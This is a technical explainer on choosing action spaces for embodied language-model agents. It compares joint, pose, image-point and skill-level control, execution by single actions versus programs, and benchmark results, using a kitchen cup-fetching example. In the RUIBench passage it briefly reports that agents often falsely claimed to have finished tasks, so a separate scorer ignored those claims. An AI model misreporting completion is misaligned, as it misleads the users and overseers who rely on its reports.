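# Designing the action space of embodied language-model agents: motion commands, skills, messages and questions to users

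## What an action space is and what its designer decides

An embodied language-model agent is a system in which a language model, usually one that also takes in images, controls a physical or simulated body. The model produces only text or text-like tokens, and the software around it accepts some of these as actions and carries them out. The action space is the set of actions the agent can choose from, with their arguments. It can include movement commands such as "move forward 0.1 m", named operations such as pick(cup), messages to another robot, and questions to a person. The designer chooses this set, and the agent cannot do anything outside it, however capable the model is.

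In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave the same language models several ways to control robots, from setting motor torques directly to steering a pretrained network that handled the joints. Switching the robot or the control method changed the scores about as much as switching the model.

### The loop, in a kitchen with two cups

A user tells a robot, "bring me my cup." Two cups stand on the kitchen counter, one blue and one white, and a second robot is working in the next room. The robot's software sends the language model a camera image, the instruction, the history so far and a description of the available actions. The model chooses an action, such as pick(blue cup). A controller, a program or trained network that turns the chosen action into movement, drives the arm. The software then returns a new image, perhaps with a line of text reporting that the gripper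 is empty. The model chooses again, and so on until it ends the episode or uses up its step budget, the number of actions or simulator steps that the designer allows.

The loop can be very simple. In one of the tests by Berman and colleagues, the model output seven numbers describing a motion of a robot arm's gripper. After every movement, it received images of the scene and force readings from the gripper, but never object coordinates.

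It can also be too slow. The same researchers report that controlling a legged robot in real time takes roughly 83 commands per second. Their models managed 0.2 to 0.4, so they paused the simulator between calls. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026), an essay on language models as operators of robots, also lists this delay among the remaining limits. The delay matters less when a robot is picking up a cup from a counter, but a legged robot can fall before the next command arrives, which is one reason to put a fast controller between the model and the motors.

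In *Embodied AI Agents*, Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025) include the user in the loop with the agent and the world, and say that an agent should talk with its user when it needs clarification. In the kitchen, for example, an agent can't tell from an image of the counter who owns which cup.

### The decision problem behind the loop

Researchers usually model such situations as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines this by the states the world can be in, the actions, the probability of each next state after an action, a reward, the possible observations, and the probability of each observation after an action. The agent sees the observations but never the state. For embodied agents, *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a language instruction and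 sets the reward to 1 if the final state of the world satisfies the instruction and 0 otherwise.

Since the state stays hidden, the agent needs a belief, which is a probability for every state, updated after each action and observation. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot somewhere in a row of four squares. It can recognise only the third square, which is the goal, and it starts with equal probabilities for the other three. It moves east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal. The probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, are now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the robot has a fair idea that it is in the fourth square, though it has seen nothing distinctive.

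In the kitchen, the robot starts out considering each cup equally likely to be the right one. Looking harder does not tell it who owns them, but asking the user can. Suppose that the user's answer identifies the right cup 95 times in 100, that bringing the right cup is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and that the robot cannot go back for the other cup. Guessing is then worth 0.5 on average. Asking first is worth 0.95 minus a penalty for interrupting the user, so asking is better as long as that penalty is below 0.45. If the robot can go back, a wrong guess does less harm and the question is worth less.

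Language models normally choose actions based on the instruction and the history in their context, without computing beliefs like this, so the formalism describes the problem rather than how the model solves it. It also does not separate acting from gathering information because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, every action generally does both. For example, a robot loses time when it stops to ask a question, and it learns about an obstacle when it drives into a wall.

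For design purposes a rough sorting is still useful, since the kinds of action need different machinery and go wrong differently:

| Kind of action | In the kitchen | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | pick(blue cup); move forward 0.1 m | Moves the robot or an object |
| Information-gathering | turn the camera; open a cupboard to look inside | Changes what the agent can know |
| Communicative | ask the user which cup; tell the second robot that the doorway is blocked | Informs or asks someone |
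| Ending | done; give up | Stops the episode, usually with a claim about how it went |

Opening a cupboard is also a physical action, so the rows overlap. The ending action is easy to overlook because it changes nothing in the kitchen. The robot needs it to stop before its budget runs out, but can also wrongly judge the task finished and stop while holding the wrong cup. The second robot makes its own choices, so the problem becomes a decision process with several agents.

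### Skills as options

Physical actions come at different levels. A low-level action specifies a movement, such as a joint target or a step of 0.1 m. A skill is a named operation, such as pick(cup), that a controller turns into many low-level actions.

The level of the actions does not determine how many there are. Yang and colleagues built four test environments. The navigation environment has eight low-level actions. One household environment has 70 skills, and the other has between 171 and 298, depending on the objects in the scene. In the fourth environment, the model positions a robot arm by choosing one of 100 values for each of three coordinates, one of 120 values for each of three angles, and whether the gripper is open or closed, which gives about 3.5 trillion distinct commands.

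The standard formal account of a skill comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who call it an option. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy, which selects low-level actions while it runs;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

For pick(blue cup), the initiation set might be the states in which the gripper is empty and the blue cup is within reach. The policy moves the gripper to the cup, correcting its path, and then closes the gripper. The option stops when the gripper holds the cup or when something has gone wrong. A rule like "give up after ten seconds" depends on more than the current state, so Sutton and colleagues also allow options whose policy and stopping rule depend on everything that has happened since the option began. An ordinary low-level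 action is also an option, one that always lasts exactly one step, so a designer can mix levels in one set without changing the mathematics.

Systems define the parts of an option differently. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote a library of 78 skills for language models playing NetHack, a dungeon game. Any skill can start at any time, and skills stop early on surprises such as a loss of health. Yang and colleagues define a high-level action as a sequence of low-level ones. Taken literally, that is narrower than an option. If someone nudges the cup, an option's policy can follow it, but a fixed sequence closes the gripper on air.

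### Adding actions and replacing them

V(O) is the best expected result that any way of choosing actions from the set O can achieve. Two facts about V(O) matter for nearly every design.

Adding an optional action x to an action set O cannot lower the best value the agent can achieve, so V(O ∪ {x}) ≥ V(O). The agent can ignore x and use any strategy that worked with the smaller set. This reasoning applies when there is a single decision maker and merely having x available has no downside.

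Replacing low-level actions with skills can limit what an agent can do. Skills consist of low-level actions, so they add no new behaviour, and removing the low-level actions may remove some. Sutton and colleagues show this in a grid of four rooms, using eight skills, called options, that each take the agent to a hallway. When the goal is in a hallway, planning with only these options finds an optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. They can never fully solve the task if the goal is in the middle of a room, because they lead only to hallways. Restoring the single-step moves makes the task solvable, and the options still speed up planning.

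Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (2013), in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (first presented in 1998), state that adding skills, which they call macro-actions, to the base actions guarantees an optimal policy, while replacing the base actions makes the problem much smaller but loses that guarantee. They also identify conditions under which a set of macro-actions comes within a chosen margin of the optimum. A loss is therefore possible but not inevitable, and its size depends on which skills the designer supplies.

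A kitchen robot whose pick(cup) skill only grasps from above cannot fetch a cup from under a low shelf, even if its arm could reach in sideways. Cupiał and colleagues observed this kind of problem in NetHack, when a guard in a vault demanded that the player drop some gold and the agent's skill library had no skill for doing so. An agent that also had the game's basic commands tried several skills without success, then used a basic command to drop the gold, walked out and went back to using skills.

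### Why a real model may do worse with more actions

V(O) describes a perfect chooser, so it doesn't show that the designer should expose every action. Extra choices can slow even a planning algorithm. Hauskrecht and colleagues note that, from an optimistic starting estimate, adding macro-actions never reduces the number of rounds that a standard planning method needs and may increase it. A language model has to read a description of every action and pick one, so each extra entry is another chance to pick badly.

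Cupiał and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence, because their mixed agents had all the skills of the skill-only agents plus the basic commands. Averaged over 14 models, the mixed agents scored 291 and the skill-only agents 318. That gap is small compared with the differences between models, but the mixed agents cost 2.3 times as much to run. The drop was much larger for small models. Llama-3.1-8B, acting without written reasoning, fell from 178 to 79, and Qwen-3.5-4B from 216 to 92. After reinforcement learning, both models reached about 90% of their skill-only scores with the mixed set, so most of the loss probably came from poor choices of action, which training can correct.

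Tests with software tools support the same conclusion, though less directly, because calling a web service differs from moving an arm. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports that the score of agents running Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78.2 in scenarios with one tool to 62.3 in scenarios with seven. Scenarios with more tools may also be harder in other ways, so the tool count may not explain the whole drop. *MCPVerse* (2025) varied the tools available for the same tasks. Claude-4-Sonnet succeeded on 62.3% of tasks with only the necessary tools, on 62.4% with more than 220, and on 44.2% with more than 550, whose descriptions took up about 140,000 tokens. Qwen3-235B-2507 improved from 44.8% with only the necessary tools to 53.2% with more than 220. In one case an extra tool let Claude-4-Sonnet work around a failed call, which is consistent with the inequality for added actions.

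Trimming the action set helps if the actions the task needs remain. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes a method that improved performance by reducing a 15-tool registry to between three and seven tools per type of task. With one model, the reduced set contained the required tools for every type. In *MCPVerse*, Qwen3-235B-2507 dropped from 53.2% to 39.4% when a cruder method, text-similarity search, preselected the tool servers. A search that misses a necessary tool has the same effect as a skill library that lacks a necessary skill.

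### From skill lists to movement tokens

Researchers used language as an action space before today's large models. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) trained one policy to follow short instructions and another to issue them. One advantage they saw was that people can read such actions, which makes failures easier to diagnose.

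*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system in which a large language model helps select a robot's next skill from a fixed list instead of writing commands freely. The model scores each skill for how well it continues the instruction, and a trained value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the current state. The system multiplies the two numbers, runs the skill with the highest product, and repeats until "done" scores highest. In an invented example with no cup in view, "pick up the cup" might score 0.5 for relevance and 0.05 for feasibility, while "find a cup" scores 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a cup. The value function acts as a graded version of an initiation set. On 101 tasks in a real kitchen, this grounding nearly doubled performance over versions without it. But the proposed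 list of 551 skills covered handling objects, drawers and navigation, not asking the user questions, so a system of this kind, faced with two equally graspable cups, takes whichever scores slightly higher.

*Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had a language model write robot programs. A program can, for example, call an object detector, count the cups it finds and branch on the count. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) contrasts this with selecting from predefined skills, because the model writes the control logic itself. The designer still decides which functions the program may call.

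*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) removed the list. Its network outputs movements as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained to map camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements. Designers now combine these approaches. For example, Berman and colleagues had general-purpose language models supervise a VLA, accepting or overriding the movements it proposed.

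The vocabulary did not settle along the way. "Primitive" in particular covers anything from a joint torque to a complete grasp:

| Source | What "primitive" refers to |
|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues | An action lasting one time step, such as a joint torque |
| Yang and colleagues | A command that fixes a displacement or rotation |
| Cupiał and colleagues | A single game command, such as a step or a kick |
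| Liang and colleagues | A control function that a program can call |
| Ahn and colleagues | A whole learned skill, such as picking up a can |

Ahn and colleagues call their skills "low-level", meaning low relative to the user's instruction. A reader comparing results across papers therefore has to check what one action does in each.

### The decisions, in order

The designer first chooses the level of the physical actions, because this determines which behaviours the robot can perform. The choice also has a large effect on success. In *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026), skills raised the success rates of three current models by 19 to 52 percentage points. Next, the designer decides whether the model gets a new observation after each action or only after a program of several. The designer then specifies each action's arguments, starting conditions and return values, and how the agent ends the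 task. These details constrain later design choices. For example, if pick accepts only the word "cup", the robot cannot act on the user's answer to "which one?"

The designer then decides what the kitchen robot can tell or ask the robot next door, and when it should interrupt its user instead of guessing. A model that asks too often or too rarely may need training, and testing with someone who answers its questions. The software must also record observations, actions, messages and results, so that a person can later find out whether the robot brought the wrong cup because it misheard, misjudged or never asked. After making these choices, the designer can compare finished action spaces, keeping the model, tasks and budget the same.

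## Choosing between motion commands and named skills

To bring a cup, the kitchen robot has to move its arm to the counter, close its gripper around the cup and lift it. The designer can let the model command these movements at many levels, from setting the angle of every joint to making a single call, `pick(blue cup)`. The level determines how many decisions the model makes and what it has to know for each.

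### Seven levels of physical action

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built the first six levels in the table below for the same robot arms. *OpenHA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the seventh, the latent code, among other levels in the video game Minecraft. The calls are made-up examples for the kitchen, with distances in metres unless marked otherwise.

| Level | Example call | The model decides | The controller decides |
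|---|---|---|---|
| Joint target | move_joints(0.10, −0.42, 0.05, −2.20, 0.02, 1.85, 0.78) | The angle of each of the arm's seven joints | How to drive the motors to those angles |
| Relative movement | move_delta(forward 0.03, down 0.05, turn 10°) | How far the gripper moves and turns from where it is now | The joint angles that produce this movement |
| Fixed step | step(down, 1 cm, 4 times) | A direction, one of a few preset sizes, and a count | The joint angles for each step |
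| Absolute pose | move_to(0.52, −0.10, 0.18, pointing down) | The gripper's final position and orientation | The joint angles and the path |
| Image point | move_to_pixel(312, 188, pointing down) | A spot in the camera image, and an orientation | Where that spot lies in space, then the angles and the path |
| Named skill | pick(blue cup) | The operation and the object | The grasp, the approach, the closing of the gripper and the lift |
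| Latent code | code 8214 | Which of 15,000 learned codes fits the moment | The whole movement |

Every level from relative movement to named skill relies on inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in a given position and orientation. At the joint level, the model has to do this calculation itself or get help.

The levels can't be strictly ranked. An absolute pose can move the gripper all the way to the cup in one call, but unlike a fixed step, it requires exact coordinates. With an image point, the model doesn't need those coordinates, but the cup has to be in the picture. A skill hides choices that may matter, such as whether the gripper takes the cup by its handle or its rim.

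Latent codes are learned from data, so nobody has to write a list of skills. In the usual method, an encoder network compresses short stretches of recorded movement into a limited set of codes, and a decoder learns to turn the codes back into movement. The agent then learns to output the codes. However, a person who finds "code 8214" in a trace can't tell what the robot was trying to do, which makes such agents hard to audit.

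### How small errors add up

Suppose fetching the cup takes 120 low-level actions, each action succeeds 99% of the time, and a single failure ruins the attempt. The attempt then succeeds with probability 0.99^120, or about 30%.

Suppose a skill replaces 20 of those actions, such as the ones that grasp the cup. The 20 actions would all have succeeded with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the skill improves the task's success rate only if it succeeds more often than that. A skill that succeeds 95% of the time raises the rate for the whole task from 30% to 35%, while one that succeeds 75% of the time lowers it to 27%. Six skills that each replace 20 actions and succeed 95% of the time would raise it to 74%.

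The calculation assumes that actions fail independently, but real errors often share a cause. On a physical robot, Bai and colleagues found that two cameras sometimes placed the same object up to 1.5 cm apart, and an offset like that can spoil every movement towards the object. Shared causes concentrate the failures in a few episodes. In the extreme case, every action fails in one episode out of 100 and none fails in the other 99, so the whole chain of 120 actions succeeds 99% of the time, as often as each single action.

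The other assumption, that a failure is final, is also too strict. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the individual actions of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, as it controlled robots with numerical commands on 12 manipulation benchmarks. The model recovered from 38.9% of its failed actions within ten further actions and from 57.7% by the end of the episode. About half of its successful episodes contained at least one failed action. But episodes with no failed actions succeeded more often (75.1%) than episodes with one or two (40.3%), though harder tasks probably account for some of that gap.

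A rough correction to the example is to assume that 57.7% of failures do no lasting harm. Each action then ruins the attempt only 0.42% of the time, and the chain of 120 succeeds in about 60% of attempts. The success rate a skill needs to be worth using also changes. It is about 92% if a failed skill ruins the attempt, for instance by knocking the cup to the floor, and about 81% if the model recovers from a failed skill as often as from a failed movement. A designer therefore needs to know what state a skill leaves the kitchen in when it fails, as well as how often it fails.

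### One robot, six levels

Bai and colleagues kept the robot, cameras and controller the same across levels, whereas most comparisons change at least one of these. Their 30 simulated tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, copying a block house from a picture, finding an egg under one of three pots, playing Simon Says and inserting a graphics card into its slot. Twenty-five tasks use one arm and five use two. At every level, the agent has the same 24 tools for looking, detecting objects, remembering and planning. Object positions come from noisy cameras, not the simulator's records. Each model reply takes eight simulated seconds, during which the arm holds still while everything else keeps moving. A separate scorer judges success and ignores the agent's claim to have finished, which was often false.

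The results below are for per-action execution, in which the model issues at most one action per arm and then observes the result. The same researchers also tested programs that run several actions, which raise the question of how long a robot should act between observations.

The coding agents are Claude Code from Anthropic, running Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex from OpenAI, running GPT-6 Astra. The third model is Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it separately for each level on 300 example episodes.

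| Level | Claude Code, success | Codex, success | Fine-tuned 4B model, success | Median replies, Claude Code / Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint target | 66.0% | 70.0% | 12.7% | 35 / 32 |
| Relative movement | 62.7% | 66.0% | 21.3% | 31 / 23 |
| Fixed step | 45.3% | 72.0% | 20.0% | 37 / 38 |
| Absolute pose | 75.3% | 74.7% | 46.7% | 29 / 23 |
| Image point | 61.3% | 64.0% | 35.3% | 28 / 20 |
| Named skill | 73.3% | 74.0% | 41.3% | 19 / 16 |

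Each success rate is measured over 150 episodes, five for each task. If the episodes are independent, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/150), or 3 to 4 percentage points. The difference between two entries then has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of less than 10 points could easily be due to chance.

By that measure, Codex shows no clear preference for any level. Its best and worst results are 10.7 points apart, but noise alone would usually put some distance between the best and worst of six results. Claude Code clearly does worse with fixed steps than with anything else, but does about equally well with poses and skills. Only the small model shows a broad pattern. It does much better with the levels that name a target (pose, point and skill) than with those that describe a movement.

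The two strong agents did just as well with a single well-chosen motion command, the absolute pose, as with named skills, so these results do not show that skills beat motion commands for them. Skills did reduce the number of decisions, with Claude Code needing 19 replies per episode with skills and 29 with poses. Using skills instead of poses also lowered the cost from $1.19 to $0.90 for Claude Code and from $1.58 to $1.09 for Codex.

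Claude Code struggled most with fixed steps in tasks that require copying something from a picture or video, solving 10% of them, compared with between 47% and 77% at the other levels. Bai and colleagues call this failure execution fragmentation, meaning the model has a clear plan but has to break it into too many small decisions. The time limit may also contribute. One of these tasks, putting a named doll to bed, allows four minutes, or 30 replies at eight seconds each, while the median episode with fixed steps took 37 replies across all tasks. But Codex used just as many replies with fixed steps and succeeded 72% of the time, so the number of decisions can't be the whole explanation.

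The good results for joint targets need a caveat because that interface includes a tool that converts a gripper pose into joint angles. The model can choose a pose, call the tool and pass on the angles, which is closer to pose control with an extra call than to setting the seven joint angles itself.

Fine-tuning changed which action level worked best for the small model. Before fine-tuning, the model did best with skills, at 6.7%, and never succeeded with poses. Afterwards, poses gave its highest score, slightly above Claude Code's result with fixed steps. A designer who chose a level by testing the model before fine-tuning would have picked skills. In the per-action form, fine-tuning cost between $200 and $900 per level, cheap enough to test more than one.

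The order also changed when Bai and colleagues repeated five of the tasks on a physical arm, with 50 episodes per level for each agent, half of them using programs. Relative movements came first for both agents, at 54% for Claude Code and 66% for Codex. Skills reached 36% and 52%, although both agents had scored 90% with them on the same five tasks in simulation. With 50 episodes the standard error is about 7 points, so neither agent's result is conclusive alone, but the two agree in direction. Relative movements probably did better because real grasps slip and real cameras are slightly inaccurate. A model that moves the gripper in small steps can look and correct its position, while a skill continues from a position that was wrong at the start.

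### Levels with different controllers

Wang and colleagues compared levels of action on more than 800 hand-checked Minecraft tasks. Their agents started from the same vision-language model with seven billion parameters and saw only the game's image. One agent wrote keyboard and mouse commands as text. The others used motion phrases such as "go forward", skills such as "chop down trees", latent codes, or grounded actions such as Mine(oak_log, [100, 200]), which combine a verb with a position in the image. The table gives average success rates in percent.

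| Level | Moving and mining | Crafting in menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard and mouse commands | 27.0 | 25.8 | 10.0 |
| Motion phrase | 27.4 | 0.0 | 4.3 |
| Verb with image position | 37.1 | 6.7 | 26.5 |
| Named skill | 11.3 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Latent code | 24.4 | 3.0 | 8.5 |

The best level of action depends on the task. Grounded actions do best in mining and combat, where the agent can usually see and point at the target. Raw keyboard and mouse commands do best in menus. The ranking can also change for individual tasks. Motion phrases succeeded almost every time at killing a sheep, and skills reached 95% at chopping down trees despite their poor average.

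The table compares combinations of action level, controller and training, so it doesn't show the effect of the level alone. Each of the higher levels had its own controller, which the researchers trained separately and according to its original design. The 11.3% score for skills may therefore reflect a controller that executes them badly. The keyboard agent has no separate controller, but it trained on 3.6 billion tokens while the others trained on 1.6 billion. The zero for motion phrases in menus is easier to interpret, because a phrase like "turn left" can't specify which item to click, however good the controller is.

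### Agents that mix or switch levels

If different tasks suit different levels, an agent might use several. Wang and colleagues propose a method called Chain of Action, in which the model first writes a high-level action and then, with that text in front of it, the low-level command that the game executes. For chopping a tree, it writes Attack(oak_log, [100, 200]), notices that this point is far off and to the left, and outputs "press W" and "turn left". In symbols, with o for the instruction and image, A for the high-level action and a for the low-level one:

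P(A, a | o) = P(A | o) · P(a | o, A)

The large model uses the high-level action as a thought rather than as a command to a separate controller, so a weak controller no longer limits the agent. This is slower because the large model has to produce every low-level command itself. With motion phrases, the rate dropped from 3.75 to 0.98 frames per second.

It is unclear how much the method helps, because Wang and colleagues report two conflicting sets of results. In one, the method raises combat success with motion phrases from 4.3% to 25.6%. In the other, the 25.6% belongs to a model trained on all levels at once, and the agent trained only on motion phrases reaches 15.8%, which is still an improvement. With grounded actions, combat success rises slightly from 26.5% to 27.4% in one set but falls to 14.8% in the other, and the mining score drops in both.

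Chain of Action always produces both levels. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained an agent to pick one level at each step. The agent, CrossHA (also known as CrossAgent), first learned from examples at all levels. It then went through reinforcement learning on single steps, where it received a reward of 1 whenever its action translated into the correct raw command, whatever level it used. In the last stage, the agent played whole episodes of 30 tasks. Its reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty for every token it wrote, so a short high-level action was preferable whenever it worked.

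On tasks outside the 30, CrossHA succeeded 49.1% of the time. The best agent with a single level, trained by the same kind of reinforcement learning, reached 42.4% using raw commands. CrossHA beat the raw-command agent in mining, by 40.0% to 28.9%, and in crafting, by 78.8% to 69.8%, and tied with it in combat. In two of the three categories, however, another specialist did better than CrossHA: motion phrases led in mining, by 41.5% to 40.0%, and grounded actions in combat, by 33.9% to 28.4%. (The paper's headline average is 54.6%, which uses a combat score of 45.1% for the same agent.)

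Without the single-step stage, CrossHA fell to 39.7%, below the raw-command agent. Having several levels available therefore helped only once the agent had learned when to use each. This fits the NetHack results, where small models also needed training to handle a mixed action set. Strong agents may manage without such training. When Bai and colleagues offered all six levels at once, along with programs, Codex succeeded on 80.7% of simulated episodes, more than with any fixed interface. Claude Code succeeded on 77.3%, a little below its best result. On the physical arm, both dropped to 44%.

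### Direct control from July to November 2026

Studies of direct control test how well a general-purpose model produces movements without named skills. For robot arms, the model usually outputs relative movements or poses of the gripper, which inverse kinematics converts into joint angles. Only sometimes does the model output joint angles directly.

In July 2026, direct control rarely worked. Berman and colleagues tested twelve models on simulated bodies including a balancing pendulum, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, a humanoid with 29 and an arm with seven. They ran 35 trials for most combinations of model and setting, and 200 for the arm, which had 40 kitchen-style tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. With direct control of the arm, success ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, completing about 11 of its 200 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the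 four-legged robot balanced by commanding its joints directly but couldn't make it stand up, and no model got the humanoid up from the floor by any method.

In the arm tasks, newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than older ones, but then tended to lose or misplace it. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a red cross over the gripper camera's image to read off which object lay there and how far away it was. Depth maps laid over the image made little difference. The model apparently needed help locating objects precisely, in a form it could query, more than it needed help moving.

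Results from the autumn are much higher. In *Embo-Harness*, a November study, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control an arm in simulated tabletop tasks. They first compared four command formats, which gave either joint angles or gripper positions, as either absolute values or changes. Success rates ranged from 43% to 48%. With 60 episodes per format, the standard error is over 6 points, which is too large to tell the formats apart.

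The equality is misleading, though, because the model usually wrote code to compute the joint angles from a gripper position and produced the angles directly in only about 30% of cases. When the researchers disabled inverse kinematics, success fell from 43.3% to 20.0% for absolute angles and from 48.3% to 16.7% for changes in angle. This supports the suspicion that strong models do well at the joint level in *RUIBench* because they can avoid doing the conversion themselves.

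The model's visual input affected success more than the format of its actions. Using images of 640 by 360 pixels instead of 224 by 126 raised success from 65.0% to 83.3%, while removing the wrist camera lowered it from 65.0% to 30.0%. Wu and colleagues also asked the model to state the positions of objects. Even with the best settings, its estimates were off by 9 cm on average, and only 28% were within 5 cm. In *RUIBench*, a detection network combined with a depth camera located objects to within 0.5 to 0.7 cm. The scenes differ, but such a large gap suggests why a small model gains so much from action levels such as image point and skill, which leave the measuring to the controller. A strong model can compensate by moving closer and looking again, which cut its average error to 7 cm.

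With all improvements combined, Wu and colleagues' system scored 83.3% on the full set of 120 tasks, compared with 57.1% for the strongest earlier system. It included a vision-language-action model that proposed movements, which GPT-6 Astra could refine. On the 20 tasks used for development, GPT-6 Astra alone scored 90.0%, and adding the vision-language-action model raised the score by about 7 points. On a physical arm, the system completed 15 of 20 attempts, including all ten at stacking blocks and packing fruit.

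The tasks, cameras and surrounding software differ between the studies, so the rise since July can't all be credited to better models. Wu and colleagues raised the same model from 43.3% to 90.0% just by changing its settings and inputs.

Language models are still weak at harder physical work. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for four models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark that gives partial credit for completed steps. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol chose target poses for the gripper. They scored 86–99% on following instructions and 69–83% on spatial reasoning, but 39–47% on general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and two-handed work. The trained robot policies on the leaderboard scored 63–66% on general manipulation.

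Huang and colleagues also switched GPT-6 Astra from gripper poses to joint movements on ten tasks. It completed nine with poses and eight with joints, but with one run per task, that difference is not meaningful. With joint control, the model sent the robot an average of 254 steps per task, against 119 with poses, because it sent more steps per decision. Joint control still took less time, 20 minutes against 33.

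### How each level fails

Agents that use joint targets, relative movements or fixed steps typically fail because small errors build up, even though no single command looks wrong. In the trace, the gripper moves a centimetre left of the cup, then a centimetre right, then down, until the budget runs out. Finer control makes this worse when the body has many joints. Huang and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra set 20 finger-joint angles per hand on a robot with human-like hands, and the model never got a stable grip on a bowl, even after they supplied the positions of the fingers and palm.

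A command that specifies an absolute pose fails when the model gives the wrong coordinates. For example, the robot reports that it has reached its target, but the next image shows the gripper closing beside the cup it was meant to grasp. The model may then repeat almost the same pose. All four models in the RoboColiseum test scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept trying and failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps.

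Du and colleagues studied direct control in more detail by requiring GPT-6 Astra to state an intention with each command. A second copy of the model then judged from the images whether the action had achieved that intention, and they checked its judgments against human labels for 400 actions. Grasping was the most common problem overall, alignment was the main problem in tasks with a tight fit, and collisions mattered in cluttered scenes. Only 0.2% of failed actions contradicted the object, order or category that the model had named.

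That last number shows that the model's movements match its choices, but not that the choices are right. In the kitchen, a robot that announces "pick up the white cup" and then does so has achieved its stated intention, even if the user's cup is the blue one. Switching between motion commands and named skills would not correct that mistake.

An agent can select a target with an image point only if the target is visible, so it can't point at the blue cup when the cup is behind the toaster. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in Minecraft, where an agent with grounded actions falls back on a general "explore" command when its target is off screen, which is less efficient than turning left. A trace with many exploratory calls and few targeted ones is a sign of this problem. Even when the cup is visible, the point can land just outside its edge, and the depth camera then measures the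 distance to the wall behind the cup.

Motion phrases have the opposite problem, since they work without a visible target but can't single out an object.

Named skills fail when the needed skill is missing or covers the wrong case. In the trace, the model then repeatedly calls the most similar available skill or tries several unsuitable ones in turn. But skills can supply knowledge that models lack. In one RoboColiseum task, GPT-6 Astra approached a pot with badly aligned grippers until the researchers told it how to grasp the pot. It then took both handles. A pick skill could include that knowledge, though only for objects its designer anticipated.

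For the kitchen robot, this favours skills for picking up and putting down, plus one motion command for the cases they miss. A good candidate is a pose command in simulation, or a relative movement on a physical arm, where small corrections matter more. If the model is small and has not been trained to choose between the skills and the motion command, the extra command may do more harm than good, so the designer should either train the model or leave the command out.

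## Deciding how much runs before the model looks again

Once the designer has chosen the actions, a separate decision remains: how many of them run before the model gets a new observation and chooses again. The same command, such as `pick(blue cup)`, fits into several forms:

- In per-action execution, the model gets a new observation after every action.
- In an action sequence, the model lists several actions and sees the results only when the last one has finished.
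- In a program, the model writes code that runs several actions, observes between them and branches on what it finds.
- Under policy supervision, a trained network, usually a VLA, produces the movements. The model reviews them or gives the network short commands to carry out.

A program can also run without any further involvement from the model. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), AI agents write, test and revise a program for a task, and the finished program then controls the robot from live observations without them.

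### The cup task in two forms

Suppose the user has already said that the blue cup is theirs. With per-action execution, and a first grasp that slips, the trace might look like this:

1. `find("blue cup")` returns a position.
2. `pick(cup)` returns "gripper empty".
3. `find("blue cup")` returns a position 2 cm further left.
4. `pick(cup)` returns "gripper holds an object".
5. `go_to("user")` returns "arrived".
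6. `hand_over()` returns "gripper empty".

A program for the same job could be:

```python
tries = 0
while not gripper_full():
    if tries == 2:
        stop("two failed grasps")
    cup = find("blue cup")
    if cup is None:
        stop("no blue cup in view")
    pick(cup)
    tries = tries + 1
go_to("user")
if not gripper_full():
    stop("cup lost on the way")
hand_over()
```

Here `stop` ends the program and passes its message to the model. The program handles the slipped grasp itself, so the model replies once instead of six times. At eight seconds per reply, that saves 40 seconds. With an action sequence of `pick`, `go_to` and `hand_over`, the robot would drive to the user with an empty gripper after the slipped grasp.

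A program reacts only to what its checks cover. `gripper_full()` is also true when the gripper has closed on the white cup, so this program would deliver that cup. A model that received an image after the grasp might detect the mistake.

### Programs in simulation

Bai and colleagues ran their 30 simulated tasks with both single actions and programs at all six levels of action. The table shows success rates in percent, with single actions listed first.

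| Level | Claude Code | Codex | Fine-tuned 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint target | 66.0 → 76.0 | 70.0 → 73.3 | 12.7 → 22.0 |
| Relative movement | 62.7 → 80.7 | 66.0 → 70.0 | 21.3 → 14.0 |
| Fixed step | 45.3 → 72.7 | 72.0 → 68.0 | 20.0 → 16.7 |
| Absolute pose | 75.3 → 72.0 | 74.7 → 76.0 | 46.7 → 30.0 |
| Image point | 61.3 → 79.3 | 64.0 → 74.0 | 35.3 → 26.7 |
| Named skill | 73.3 → 69.3 | 74.0 → 75.3 | 41.3 → 41.3 |
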